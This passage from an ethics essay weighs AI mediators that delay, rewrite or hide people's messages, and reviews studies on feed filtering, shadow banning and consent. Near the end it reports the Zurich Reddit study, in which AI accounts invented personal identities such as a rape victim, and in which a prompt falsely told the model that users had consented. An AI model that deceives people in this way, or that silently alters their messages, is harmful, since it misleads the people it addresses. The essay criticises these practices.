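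Interviews suggest several reasons. One junior thought the AI had put an idea too formally and said, "I would have said it differently." Another found that the eight-turn wait made it hard to make a point at the right moment. Lee and colleagues conclude that the delay and changed tone made people's contributions feel less authentically theirs. Juniors also watched the group ignore their ideas. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

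Lee and colleagues also report that some juniors found the channel a safer way to dissent. The evidence is weak, because the remark they cite came from a senior, who thought the junior seemed more willing to speak with the AI apparently on the junior's side. The channel might still be valuable where people could lose their jobs for dissenting openly, a risk that a short role-play can't reproduce. The study also doesn't show how much harm the delay did by itself, because the same messages also lost their original wording and their author's name.

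People read meaning into how long a machine takes to answer. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people used a chatbot that began each answer after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Those who waited 2 seconds rated its answers as less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited longer did, although the same model wrote them all. Participants often took a longer wait as a sign that the AI was deliberating, though some became frustrated or doubted that it was reliable. The researchers had added the delay themselves, so it was not evidence of deliberation.

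The study concerned answers from an AI, but people may also guess at why another person is slow to reply. If Ben asks Ana whether their mother is all right and the app holds Ana's answer for ten minutes, he may think that she is sulking or that the news is bad, even though the operator caused the delay.

Familiar forms of delay avoid some of these problems because people know about them. A cooling-off period in consumer law gives buyers a set time to cancel a purchase. Gmail can hold an email for a few seconds after the sender presses Send, with an Undo button on the screen. Both give people time to change their minds. With the disguised delay, Ana thinks her message is already on its way, so she can't take it back if she calms down after five minutes. The delay can only affect what she writes next.

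Slow mode, which chat services such as Discord and Twitch offer, makes members wait a set time after posting before they can post again. The rule applies whatever the message says, so no classifier has to judge its tone. The wait can slow a quarrel, but it wouldn't delay Ana's first message.

### The recipient's false impression

A sender's agreement to use an AI mediator doesn't prevent the recipient from being misled. In Lee and colleagues' study, the juniors chose to speak through the AI, but the seniors hadn't agreed to anything and were mistaken about who disagreed with them. That mistake also hurt the juniors, because the seniors dismissed objections they might have considered from a colleague.

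This can happen even when senders read and approve every word. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political issues. A chatbot then wrote a version based on each person's rating of the issue, notes or full paragraph, which the person could edit until it reflected their opinion. The writers changed the AI version only 23 per cent of the time, and preferred it to their own in 63 per cent of cases. Another 10,017 people rated both kinds of paragraph without knowing that AI was involved.

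When people wrote with AI, readers rated them 7.8 points more confident, 4.5 points more extreme, 4.5 points friendlier and 3.7 points less angry on 100-point scales than when the same people wrote without it. They also seemed better educated and richer. When the chatbot had the whole paragraph to work from, as a mediator would, the average distortion was about half as large as when it had only a rating or notes.

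Writers disliked the idea of AI making their politics look more extreme, but warning them that it tends to do so didn't make them edit more or choose their own text more often. Telling the chatbot to preserve their position didn't reliably help either. The researchers then generated several versions of each paragraph and used the one predicted to distort the writer's position least. This cut the exaggeration by more than half, but writers preferred the AI text in only 49 per cent of cases, down from 59. An operator that wants people to accept its suggestions therefore has a reason to leave the distortion in.

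The false impressions also affected how readers treated writers. In a game with real money, readers entrusted about 1.6p more of a 20p stake to writers who had used AI. The advantage was larger for paragraphs in which the AI had most changed how the writer came across.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* that extensive AI use led to nearly 70 per cent more essays that stayed neutral on the question, whereas Röttger and colleagues' writers came across as more extreme. The difference may lie in the task, since Röttger and colleagues gave the chatbot each writer's position to defend. Abdulhai and colleagues also found that AI changed the meaning of essays even when asked only to correct the grammar. In a study described by Mehrotra (2026) in *AI tools can quietly shift your opinions*, AI tools pushed social media posts towards one side of a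 debate even when instructed to keep the meaning. An AI mediator asked to change only the tone of a message may therefore also change its meaning.

These were essays and posts, not messages between siblings. Ben has known Ana all his life and might notice that a sentence doesn't sound like her. But he also has more reason than a stranger to care what her words reveal. He learns from a message that their mother fell, and from its tone how Ana feels about him. Ana can vouch for the news, and for the claim that she was upset, by approving a suggested version. But the wording may also suggest that she had calmed down or searched for a kinder way to put it, and her approval doesn't make that true. SpeakSoftly, the chat app for couples, reduces this problem by making writers write the final wording themselves.

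People have always had help with difficult letters, and such help is hard to call deceptive where readers expect it, as with a greetings card, or where only the content matters. It is easier to call deceptive in an apology, which people value partly as evidence of effort and regret. Yang and colleagues cite research in which recipients could find AI-generated apologies hollow and want more personal signs before they forgave. If Ben forgives Ana because she seems to have thought hard about her words, when she only tapped a button, his forgiveness is based partly on effort she didn't make.

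Delaying a message can mislead the recipient even if the wording doesn't change. Suppose Ana has agreed to let an app hold her angry messages for ten minutes, and at 8:00 she writes one calling Ben a selfish coward. At 8:05, before he has received it, Ben writes, "Just heard about Mum. I'm so sorry, I'm driving over now." At 8:10, the app delivers Ana's message below his. Ben will take it as her reply unless the app shows him when she wrote it.

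## What happens when the AI makes messages less visible?

Demoting Ana's message without announcing it is a form of visibility reduction, which means hiding a message by default or ranking it lower instead of deleting it. Nearly every large platform does something similar to posts that almost break its rules. Until recently, there was little public evidence of how this affects people who read and write on these platforms.

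### How platforms hide and demote posts

A filter leaves out any message whose classifier score reaches the operator's threshold, unless the reader asks to see everything. Downranking is more gradual. Ranking software typically estimates how likely a reader is to like, share or answer each post, and puts the posts with the highest estimates first. The operator can add a penalty that moves certain posts down the list. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on X in which the number of places a post dropped was its position in the feed multiplied by its hostility score and then by ten. A post in third place with a score of 4 therefore dropped 120 places. Half of the participants viewed no more than 94 posts a day, so many would never have reached it.

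Platforms often demote posts that break no rules. Under its "remove, reduce, inform" policy, Meta removes posts that violate its rules and reduces the distribution of "problematic" ones that don't. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) cites a 2018 note by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that helps to explain why. He observed that posts attract more engagement the closer they come to the limit of what a platform allows, even when people say afterwards that they disliked them. A feed that ranks posts by expected engagement will therefore favour such posts unless the operator penalises them.

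Senders usually can't tell when this happens to them. *Censorship Chokepoints* (2025) summarises four types of hidden restriction that Risius and Blasiak identified. In a ghost ban, only the author can see the post. A search ban removes it from search results, and a search suggestion ban removes it from the suggestions that appear as people type. Downtiering, the type that affects Ana, lowers its position in the feed. In all four cases, authors can still see their own posts, so the main clue is a lack of response, which could also mean that the post was dull or that everyone was busy.

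### Two trials on Nextdoor

Grüning and Katsaros tested filtering in two randomised trials on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, each with 100,000 members. In the first trial, in 2022, Nextdoor hid offensive comments from half of the members. A comment qualified for hiding if at least one person had reported it as hurtful or harmful and a model predicted that community moderators would vote to remove it. Because the filter acted only after a report, many people had already read a comment by the time it disappeared. Views of offensive comments fell by only 12 per cent.

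In the second trial, which began in November 2023, Nextdoor screened posts and comments without waiting for reports. Perspective, a free classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, scored those in English for toxicity almost as soon as they appeared. Nextdoor hid anything that scored at least 0.70 out of 1 from the feeds of half the members, and suppressed notifications that would have led them to it. Views of offensive posts fell by 95 per cent.

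Neither trial found a detectable change in how often members visited Nextdoor, how much they read or how much they posted. Members who saw fewer offensive posts did not write fewer themselves. Of 24 measures of behaviour and content across the two trials, only the average toxicity of the comments members viewed changed reliably. It fell by 4.8 per cent with the filter and 2.6 per cent without it. The results should reassure platforms that fear filtering will drive people away.

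Grüning and Katsaros argue that the second trial rules out a weak filter as the reason nothing changed. But only about one in 1,700 of the posts viewed by members without the filter was offensive, so removing nearly all such posts barely altered what people saw.

The trials also can't show how people respond when fewer others see their posts, because Nextdoor randomised readers. An offensive post disappeared from the same people's feeds whichever group its author was in. So the finding that people wrote as many offensive posts as before only shows how members respond to seeing less hostility.

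In the first trial, members could use a switch on each discussion to change from "Filter Comments" to "All Comments". They used it less than 1 per cent of the times it appeared. Perhaps most were happy with the filter, but some may not have noticed the switch, and others had no reason to think they were missing anything. Twitter's users overrode 69 per cent of its prompts, but they had written the messages and knew what they would lose by following the prompts. Readers can't judge whether a hidden comment is worth reading until they have read it. The switch gave readers a choice but did nothing for the people who wrote the hidden comments, and Nextdoor did not tell them their comments were hidden.

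### Deletion with a warning on Facebook

Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, studied how moderation affects commenters. They analysed 412 million comments that American adults posted on Facebook in the summer of 2022. A classifier scored the comments for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments above one threshold without notifying the commenters, and readers saw them only if they chose to show all comments. It deleted comments above a higher threshold and sent the commenters a warning.

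The researchers did not randomly assign comments to be deleted, but compared those that scored just below the deletion threshold with those that scored just above it. If the threshold were 0.900, comments scoring 0.899 and 0.901 would be very similar, but Facebook would normally delete only the second. If the people who wrote them later behave differently, the deletion is the likely cause.

Deleting a comment by a first-time offender reduced the number of their comments that were hidden or deleted over the following week by about 0.12, roughly half the average of 0.23 for authors just below the threshold. People whose comments were deleted also commented less at first. That effect was no longer detectable after three weeks, but the reduction in rule-breaking was still there after four. Hiding a comment had no statistically significant effect on how much its author wrote or how often they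 broke the rules.

Grüning and Katsaros think the warning is the most straightforward explanation for this contrast, since commenters can't learn from a sanction they don't know about. This is plausible, but the two measures differed in other ways. Deletion removed the comment completely and applied to comments with higher scores. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that hiding might have a stronger effect at a different threshold.

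Deletion also reduced rule-breaking by other people in discussions that had 20 or fewer comments at the time. These people had received no warning and could not see that Facebook had deleted anything, so they probably behaved better because they had less to react to. The warning therefore can't explain the whole effect.

The study also doesn't show that warned authors came to agree with the rules. Facebook suspended repeat offenders from posting for a day, so some people may simply have feared a penalty. Still, a warned author at least has the chance to reconsider. If Ana's operator hopes she will write more gently next time, secretly demoting her message is a poor method, because she doesn't know anything happened.

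### Reordering political feeds

The filter on Nextdoor changed very little of what most people saw. Two experiments with political posts changed more, and both affected how participants felt about people they disagreed with.

Piccardi and colleagues recruited American users of X who identified as Democrats or Republicans, and 1,256 completed the study in the summer of 2024. A browser extension sent their feeds to a language model, which checked each political post for eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party and support for political violence. Posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw. For a week, the extension moved these posts down in some people's feeds and added more of them to other people's. Control groups kept their usual feeds.

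Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 degrees (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The researchers compare each shift to at least three years of the long-term rise in hostility between the parties. But the estimates are imprecise, and the true benefit of seeing fewer hostile posts could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but a survey after the experiment found no lasting difference in emotions.

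The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested a wider range of changes for much longer. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, studied 9,386 people who used Facebook, X and Reddit on desktop computers. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 presidential election. Some participants kept the platforms' normal rankings, and the rest had one of five alternatives:

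- One algorithm moved up posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Another did the same and also moved down posts containing insults or moral outrage.
- A third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- A fourth replaced them with posts likely to appeal to both parties' supporters.
- The last added news from credible sources across the political spectrum.

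Together, the five algorithms reduced hostility between the parties by 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt less warmly towards their own. The algorithms had no detectable effect on empathy for the other side or support for political violence. Individually, only the algorithm that added news and the one that moved insults and outrage down had a reliable effect on hostility.

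Participants with the new algorithms also reported slightly fewer positive experiences on social media, mainly because of the algorithms that added news or challenged stereotypes. The algorithm that demoted insults had no reliable effect on these experiences, so reducing hostility doesn't necessarily make a feed less enjoyable.

Participants in both experiments had agreed to join a study but did not know which ranking they had, which raises separate ethical questions about consent. When Piccardi and colleagues asked whether the extension had affected their experience of X, 74 per cent had noticed nothing, and others guessed at changes the researchers had not made. Their feelings about fellow citizens had shifted slightly, and few could have explained why. Susser and colleagues would call such influence hidden, even if its effects are welcome.

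### Less hostility, more loneliness

*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, a University of Warwick working paper by Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), found that hiding toxic posts worsened people's mental health. We would expect the opposite if such posts make people angry and sad. The researchers gave desktop users a browser extension that hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit from a randomly chosen group. When it hid a post, the posts below moved up to close the gap. Toxic items fell from nearly 8 per cent of what that group saw to almost none.

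After six weeks, the filter had worsened symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms of either rose by 12 percentage points, and loneliness increased by 0.34 standard deviations. The extension hid a similar amount of material at random for some people in the control group, and this had no reliable effect on their mental health. So the harm seems to come from losing the toxic posts in particular, not from having a shorter feed.

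The researchers' explanation is that hostile posts often come from people who matter to the reader, and an angry post by a friend shows what is bothering that friend. The harm was greater among participants who saw a larger share of posts from acquaintances rather than from public figures and organisations. Political posts may have mattered for a similar reason. On Facebook, 48 per cent of the toxic political posts supported the participant's own side, 11 per cent supported the other, and the rest were unclear. The filter therefore hid many angry posts written by participants' political allies.

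The filter was also broad, hiding any post that scored at least 0.33 on Perspective, the score at which about a third of human raters would be expected to call a post toxic. Many of the hidden posts would have seemed acceptable to most readers. Nextdoor used a much higher threshold of 0.70 for what counted as offensive.

This is one experiment, and its main analysis covers only 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled, though people were no more likely to drop out of one group than the other. The loneliness result comes from an even smaller group, because the researchers added those questions partway through. When they included later answers from the earlier participants, the estimated increase fell to 0.21 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being in their much larger study, but only one of their algorithms specifically demoted toxic posts, and it left those posts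 available further down the feed.

The Nextdoor trials could not have detected this kind of harm because they measured what people did, not how they felt. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest labelling toxic posts and letting readers decide whether to open them, or moderating friends' posts more lightly than those of influencers and institutions. A label would suit Ben better than a demotion. He could put off reading an angry message until the morning and still know that his sister had written and was upset.

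### Suspected shadow bans

People who think a platform is secretly restricting their posts usually call it shadow banning. *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning* (Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan, 2020) defines this as limiting the visibility of some users without their knowledge. Twitter denied the practice at the time and sometimes blamed bugs. After examining more than 2.5 million profiles, the researchers concluded that bugs were a statistically unlikely explanation. The restrictions seemed to affect groups of users who interacted with each other, whereas random faults would have been more scattered. *Revealing The Secret Power* (Galeazzi, Paudel and colleagues, 2024) reports that the platform began to acknowledge reducing visibility in its 2024 terms of service.

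People who suspect that a platform is hiding their posts may change their behaviour, whether or not they are right. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) reviews research on creators who believe that TikTok buries posts about marginalised identities or unpopular politics. These creators change what they post to test the suspected penalty or avoid it. In an American survey cited in the paper, users most often diagnosed their own shadow ban by noticing a drop in engagement, which 44 per cent mentioned, while 42 per cent mentioned checking from a second account.

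A drop in engagement is poor evidence that a platform has demoted someone's posts, since audiences lose interest for many reasons. But when a platform demotes posts in secret, people have no better evidence. Some will censor themselves to avoid a penalty that never existed. Others will wrongly blame the platform or their friends for the lack of response. If Ana learned that the family chat sometimes demotes messages, she might wonder whether it had demoted each message Ben didn't answer, including the ones he had read.

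### What audits can establish

Outside researchers can sometimes find patterns that individual users can't. Galeazzi and colleagues analysed the view counts of about 40 million tweets on the war in Ukraine and the 2024 American election, allowing for each author's popularity. Tweets with links to other websites typically got about an eighth as many views as tweets without such links in the Ukraine set, and about a quarter as many in the election set, whatever the link's politics or reliability. They found no systematic penalty against particular communities, although some prominent accounts of similar popularity had very different visibility.

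A plausible explanation is that the platform wants to keep people from leaving, but view counts can't prove it. Links might also get fewer views because people share them less. Galeazzi and colleagues think such alternatives unlikely, but acknowledge they can't establish the cause without access to the ranking system.

Audits can also find suppression that isn't there. Ibrahim and Girmay recorded the views of 2,753 political videos from 67 TikTok accounts every hour for most of April 2026. When they treated each hourly reading as a separate observation, one side of the Israel/Palestine debate appeared to get less reach than the other, and the calculated probability of a gap that large arising by chance was less than 1 in 10¹⁴⁰. But hourly readings of the same video are nearly identical, so counting them separately greatly overstated the amount of independent evidence. When they compared accounts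 instead, the gap disappeared.

They also assigned the accounts to sides at random, so that no real difference between the sides could exist. The hourly method still found a "significant" gap 95 per cent of the time. With so few accounts, their better method could rule out only moderate or large differences, so it doesn't prove that TikTok treats everyone equally. View counts also can't show whether a video was demoted or just unpopular, which only the platform's own records could reveal.

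Publishing the ranking code can still leave a platform's preferences hidden. X released new code in January 2026, and PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that it ranks posts by predicted engagement instead of by hand-written features. Earlier versions contained references to Elon Musk's posts and to the two main American parties. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* points out that any preference for particular people or parties would now be inside the trained model, where reading the code won't reveal it.

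A perfect audit of a whole platform could show that angry messages lose half their readers on average, but it would not show whether Ben saw Ana's message, which is what she needs to know.

### Readers and senders

Making a message less visible affects both its sender and its readers, and what is good for one may be bad for the other. It changes readers' impression of other people. On a social network, a feed that ranks posts by engagement can make the public look angrier than it is, so moving hostile posts down might make readers' impression more accurate. A family chat that shows messages in the order they arrive doesn't have this distortion, so demoting Ana's message would give Ben a calmer but less accurate impression of his sister.

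Senders still believe that people are seeing their messages, and they act on that belief. Ana doesn't ring Ben about the fall because she thinks she has already told him. Someone who posts a blunt warning about a dangerous road may not knock on the neighbours' doors. If they get no replies, they may conclude that people don't care.

A notice to only the writer or only the reader leaves the other uninformed. Nextdoor's switch let readers know that a filter existed, but Nextdoor didn't tell people when it hid their comments. EU law requires large platforms to notify people when they demote their posts, but that notice doesn't tell readers what they are missing. To inform both people in Ana's case, the app would have to tell her that it had moved her message down and show Ben that a message from his sister was waiting.

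## Does telling people, or getting their consent, make it legitimate?

The disguised delay, the silent rewrite and the unannounced demotion all hide something from Ana. An operator could answer that objection by telling people what it does or by getting their agreement first, and either can happen without the other. Passengers who hear that their train won't stop at their station know what is happening but haven't agreed to it. Patients in a drug trial agree to take either the drug or a placebo without knowing which they will get.

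### What an operator can disclose

*The Ethics of Nudge* (Bovens, 2008) distinguishes two kinds of transparency. With type transparency, people know that an organisation uses a certain method of influence. With token transparency, they can recognise each use of it. Ana has type transparency if a help page includes the line "we sometimes delay heated messages", and token transparency if a notice appears on her screen when the app holds her message.

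Bovens uses subliminal images to show why it matters whether people can see a method being used, even if they have been told about it. Suppose a government announces that it will fight obesity by inserting pictures of people happily eating carrots into a television programme, too briefly for anyone to notice. Thaler and Sunstein object to such methods even when the government announces them, because viewers can't monitor what it does. For example, the government might add an advert for itself before the next election. By contrast, when a cafeteria arranges its food to encourage healthy eating, anyone can see where the food is.

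Bovens requires only that a watchful person could spot each nudge and work out its intention. This protects people who never wanted anyone to steer them, including those outvoted by a majority that did. He doesn't ask the cafeteria to put up a sign explaining its layout, since he thinks such techniques "work best in the dark".

An app can disclose a delay without disclosing its purpose. "We're holding this message for ten minutes" doesn't tell Ana whether the reason is her tone or a spam check. Hansen, in *Notes on the limits of nudge ethics manipulation*, calls a nudge transparent only if the people affected can infer who is behind it, what it is for and how it works.

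The open prompt passes Bovens's test, but a general notice wouldn't be enough for the other three versions to pass. However watchful Ana is, she can't see Ben's screen, so she can't tell whether the app has rewritten or demoted her message unless she asks him. She might notice that her angry messages tend to be slow, but she couldn't tell a ten-minute hold from a bad connection.

Notices at each intervention also have a drawback. If the app tells Ben that it moved his sister's message down "because it may be hostile", the notice suggests to him that she was being hostile. If her message was harmless, the notice does more damage than moving the message did.

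### The publicity principle

In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein borrow the publicity principle from the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that a society must be able to acknowledge its principles of justice openly. Under their version, a government may not adopt any policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its citizens. They recommend the same test to private organisations.

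In the disguised delay, the principle separates the hold from the false word "sending". The operator could easily defend the hold, because people regret what they write in anger and ten minutes is a short wait. But once it explained this, the disguise would stop working, since anyone whose message took more than a few seconds would suspect a hold, even if they just had a weak signal. An operator that says it must keep quiet for that reason admits that the policy depends on users' ignorance. The false label is unnecessary if the hold works just as well with an honest one.

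Some policies that rely on surprise still work when people know about them. A railway can announce that it carries out random ticket inspections, and passengers still won't know when an inspector will board. The announcement doesn't expose a false statement, because the inspections don't involve one.

Hansen and Jespersen argue in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* that satisfying the publicity principle doesn't necessarily make a nudge acceptable. One weakness is that the test relies on the operator's own confidence. A company convinced that families are better off without insults might defend the silent rewrite on television, even though many of its users would be appalled. The test also requires only that the operator could defend the policy, so an operator can pass it without disclosing anything.

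### Nudges that survive disclosure

*Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015) tested the prediction in Bovens's remark about the dark. Several hundred Carnegie Mellon alumni and New York Times readers filled in a hypothetical advance directive, a document in which people state what medical treatment they would want if they became too ill to say. A randomly chosen half got a form with answers already ticked to decline five life-prolonging treatments, such as a feeding tube, in favour of comfort, and the rest got one ticked to accept them.

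Among people who received no warning, 46.9 per cent of choices favoured comfort when the form had comfort already ticked, compared with 30.2 per cent when it had the treatments ticked, a gap of 17 percentage points. The gap was about 10 points among people who were told beforehand that the study was about defaults, that their form would have answers ticked, and that another group would get the opposite answers. The warning seems to have weakened the default's effect without removing it, although among those warned, the effect was statistically reliable only for dialysis and for the average of all five treatments.

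*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 23 publications with a total of 15,855 participants. Disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than covert ones, by 0.12 standard deviations. That advantage is doubtful, because it disappeared among studies that also had a group without any nudge, and different corrections for unpublished results gave estimates from just below zero to 0.40. In some studies, the disclosure also asked people to help the researchers, which probably inflated the effect. Disclosure had no reliable effect on how people felt about the nudge or whoever was behind it.

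There is fairly good evidence that defaults still work when they are disclosed, at least in online experiments with little at stake. This evidence is much less informative about AI mediators. Defaults accounted for 88 per cent of the results, and only two of the experiments took place in the field, both involving food. No study in this literature tested a labelled delay or an announced demotion.

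David Hagmann, one of Loewenstein's co-authors, said in a Carnegie Mellon University press release that nudges do not work by deceiving people and "therefore can be employed without ethical concerns", provided the default is the one that is best for the individual. His claim about deception follows from the experiment, since an influence that survives disclosure didn't need secrecy. But his ethical conclusion doesn't follow, because an influence can be open and still not work through reasons, just as two lines in a well-known optical illusion still look unequal after you have measured them.

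Loewenstein and colleagues' data illustrate this. After the first form, people who had received no warning learned about the defaults and filled in a form with nothing ticked, but the gap between the two groups was still 11 points. By then they knew the researchers had assigned the ticked answers at random, so those answers were not advice about feeding tubes or ventilators. The ticks still affected what people said they wanted at the end of their lives. Some participants may have thought about their first answers and seen no reason to change them, but the random ticks had helped to produce those answers. The failed warnings about slanted writing suggestions are similar evidence.

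How much disclosure achieves therefore depends on how manipulation is defined. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation is hidden, so an influence that people know about isn't manipulation. On Gorin's account, a default that doesn't track reasons may be manipulative even if the operator announces it prominently. De Marco and Douglas argue in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* that people may be able to resist a nudge that isn't transparent. An operator would have to check both whether users know about an intervention and whether they can resist it.

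### From terms of service to self-nudging

Consent can legitimise an influence that doesn't work through reasons. Bovens gives the example of a dieter who puts carrots at the front of the fridge and later grabs one because it is nearest. The carrot's position is no reason to eat it, but the dieter chose the arrangement and has nothing to complain about. The philosopher Samuli Reijula and the psychologist Ralph Hertwig call this self-nudging, and argue that people can learn to design their own surroundings instead of leaving that to governments and companies.

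Ana could do the same by setting the app, while she is calm, to hold any angry message to Ben for ten minutes. This is the strongest form of consent to friction, because she picks the problem, the method and the person it applies to. But it covers only what she had in mind. She made the rule to stop insults and wasn't thinking of emergencies, so if she is furious because their mother has fallen, she needs a button that sends the message at once.

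With opt-in consent, the operator designs the intervention, but it stays off until the user turns it on. The user still has to choose it deliberately, though they may know little about how the classifier behaves. With an opt-out, the intervention is on from the start and the user can switch it off. Accepting terms of service is the weakest form of consent. Ana accepted them all at once, probably without reading them, to join a chat her family already used, and she could refuse only by staying out.

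Low use of an opt-out doesn't prove consent, though operators often treat it as evidence of consent. Few Nextdoor members use the platform's filter switch, but they may approve of the filter, not know about it, or have put off looking at the settings. If answers ticked in advance by a stranger can influence people's end-of-life choices, having a chat setting already switched on will surely influence whether people keep it.

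An operator can randomly vary whether a pause prompt starts on or off to test whether users who keep it approve of it or just leave the default alone. If 97 per cent keep the prompt when it starts on, but only 6 per cent turn it on when it starts off, most people are just keeping the default. If about 80 per cent end up with the prompt either way, most of them probably want it. To rule out the possibility that users don't know about the setting, the operator could show everyone the two options with a one-line description and ask them to pick one before their first message.

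### Whose consent?

Suppose Ana opts in to the rewrite. The app no longer deceives her, but it still deceives Ben, and she is now a party to that deception. She can give up her own claim to an honest account of what the app does with her message, but not Ben's.

Requiring both people's consent would suit a family chat, where everyone could agree that the app may soften messages and mark the ones it has changed. But that requirement is too strict when one person needs protection from the other. A mother who filters abusive messages from a former husband shouldn't need his permission, because nobody is entitled to have their insults read. In some cases even telling him about the filter could put her at risk.

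One person's consent can be enough for a filter on what that person reads, if important facts still reach them, but it isn't enough for disguising what someone else reads. A recipient who installs a filter knowingly accepts a less complete view of someone else's messages. The sender loses only an attentive reader, which was never guaranteed, although they may wrongly believe that an urgent fact got through. A sender who turns on a hidden rewrite gives the recipient a less accurate view without the recipient knowing.

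### Consent to an unknown treatment

Researchers often can't tell participants everything without spoiling the result. People in the trials that reordered political feeds had agreed to take part but didn't know which ranking they had. In *Informed consent is central to research ethics*, Trott explains the usual justification, that participants can consent to a study's risks even if they are misled about its purpose. He also distinguishes deception from incomplete disclosure, since researchers needn't explain their whole theory.

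Consent of this kind covers a range of treatments. If Ana agrees to a month in which the app may reorder her messages, she has accepted demotion without knowing whether or when it will happen. She hasn't accepted rewriting, which carries different risks. The range must be specific enough for her to refuse it, so "we may test new features" is too vague. Ana's consent also doesn't cover Ben, just as people who joined the reranking trials couldn't consent for the strangers whose posts moved down their feeds.

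### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

Facebook relied on the weakest form of consent in a one-week experiment on the feeds of 689,003 users in January 2012. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published it in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. For some users, software left out a share of friends' posts that contained positive words, and for others it left out a share of those that contained negative words. For control groups, it left out a similar share of posts at random.

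People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative ones. Seeing fewer negative posts had the opposite effect. The changes were tiny, but even an average effect that small can matter across hundreds of thousands of people.

The paper's defence was that every user had agreed to Facebook's data use policy on joining, and that this amounted to informed consent. Defenders also pointed out that Facebook filtered everyone's feed anyway, and that users could still find the missing posts on their friends' pages. But the policy didn't mention research until May 2012, four months after the experiment. Even if it had, a general reference to research wouldn't have told users that Facebook might try to change their mood. The journal, *PNAS*, later published an expression of concern that the study might not have fully followed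 the principles of getting informed consent and letting people opt out. The journal also noted that Facebook, as a private company, didn't have to follow the federal rules on research with human subjects. Kramer, who worked at Facebook, wrote that the benefits of the paper might not have justified the anxiety it caused.

The comparison with ordinary filtering is the better of the two defences, but it resembles the argument that some framing is unavoidable. Although Facebook had to put the posts in some order, it didn't have to choose that order to test whether it could make people sadder.

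### AI comments on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to argue with people on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members where people post opinions and invite others to change their minds. The accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The researchers didn't claim that anyone had consented, and the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI.

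The moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. The CMV Mod Team (2025), in *META*, listed some identities the AI had adopted, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Another model had used the earlier posts of the people the AI was addressing to infer their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* printed the prompt for that task, which falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and told the model it needn't worry about privacy.

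The researchers' main defence was that people who know about an experiment don't behave as they would when a malicious operator targets them (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). They also said that a person had checked every comment for harm, and that 10 to 15 posts a day were negligible on a forum that gets about 7,000. In their message to the moderators, they said that members of this forum ask for arguments against their own views.

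That last point has some force, because people on r/changemyview have agreed to let others persuade them, which few people in a family chat have done. But they agreed to hear arguments from people, under rules that excluded hidden AI. When a commenter writes "I am a black man" or describes having been abused, readers treat it as first-hand testimony. Here the testimony was invented, which members hadn't agreed to.

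In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst says researchers may do without prior consent only if the risk is no greater than in daily life, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge is worth it. They must also tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Hurst thought the study probably wasn't low-risk because of the false trauma therapist.

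It is less clear whether another method would have worked. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on its members. That method avoids deceiving people, but it can't show how they respond to an AI they think is a person, which the Zurich team wanted to know.

The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. According to the moderators, the researchers also switched from arguments based on general values to personalised ones without consulting the committee again. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. It first defended publication, saying the insights were important and the risks minimal, but the researchers later decided not to publish.

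Hurst also thinks the researchers needed the moderators' permission, much as someone studying a school asks its administration first. The moderators would have refused. One told Retraction Watch that the moderators gladly help researchers who ask beforehand, but object to "actively manipulating members of the subreddit rather than simply observing data" (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025).

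Permission from the moderators would have dealt with the broken rules and given members someone to ask hard questions on their behalf, but it wouldn't have made it acceptable to tell a member a false story of abuse. Someone who runs a group can agree to some trials on its behalf, but not to the deception of individual members. If Ana had set up the family chat, she could accept a test of slower notifications for everyone in it, but she couldn't consent for Ben to be misled by the operator about what his sister had written.

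## Does a good purpose excuse it?

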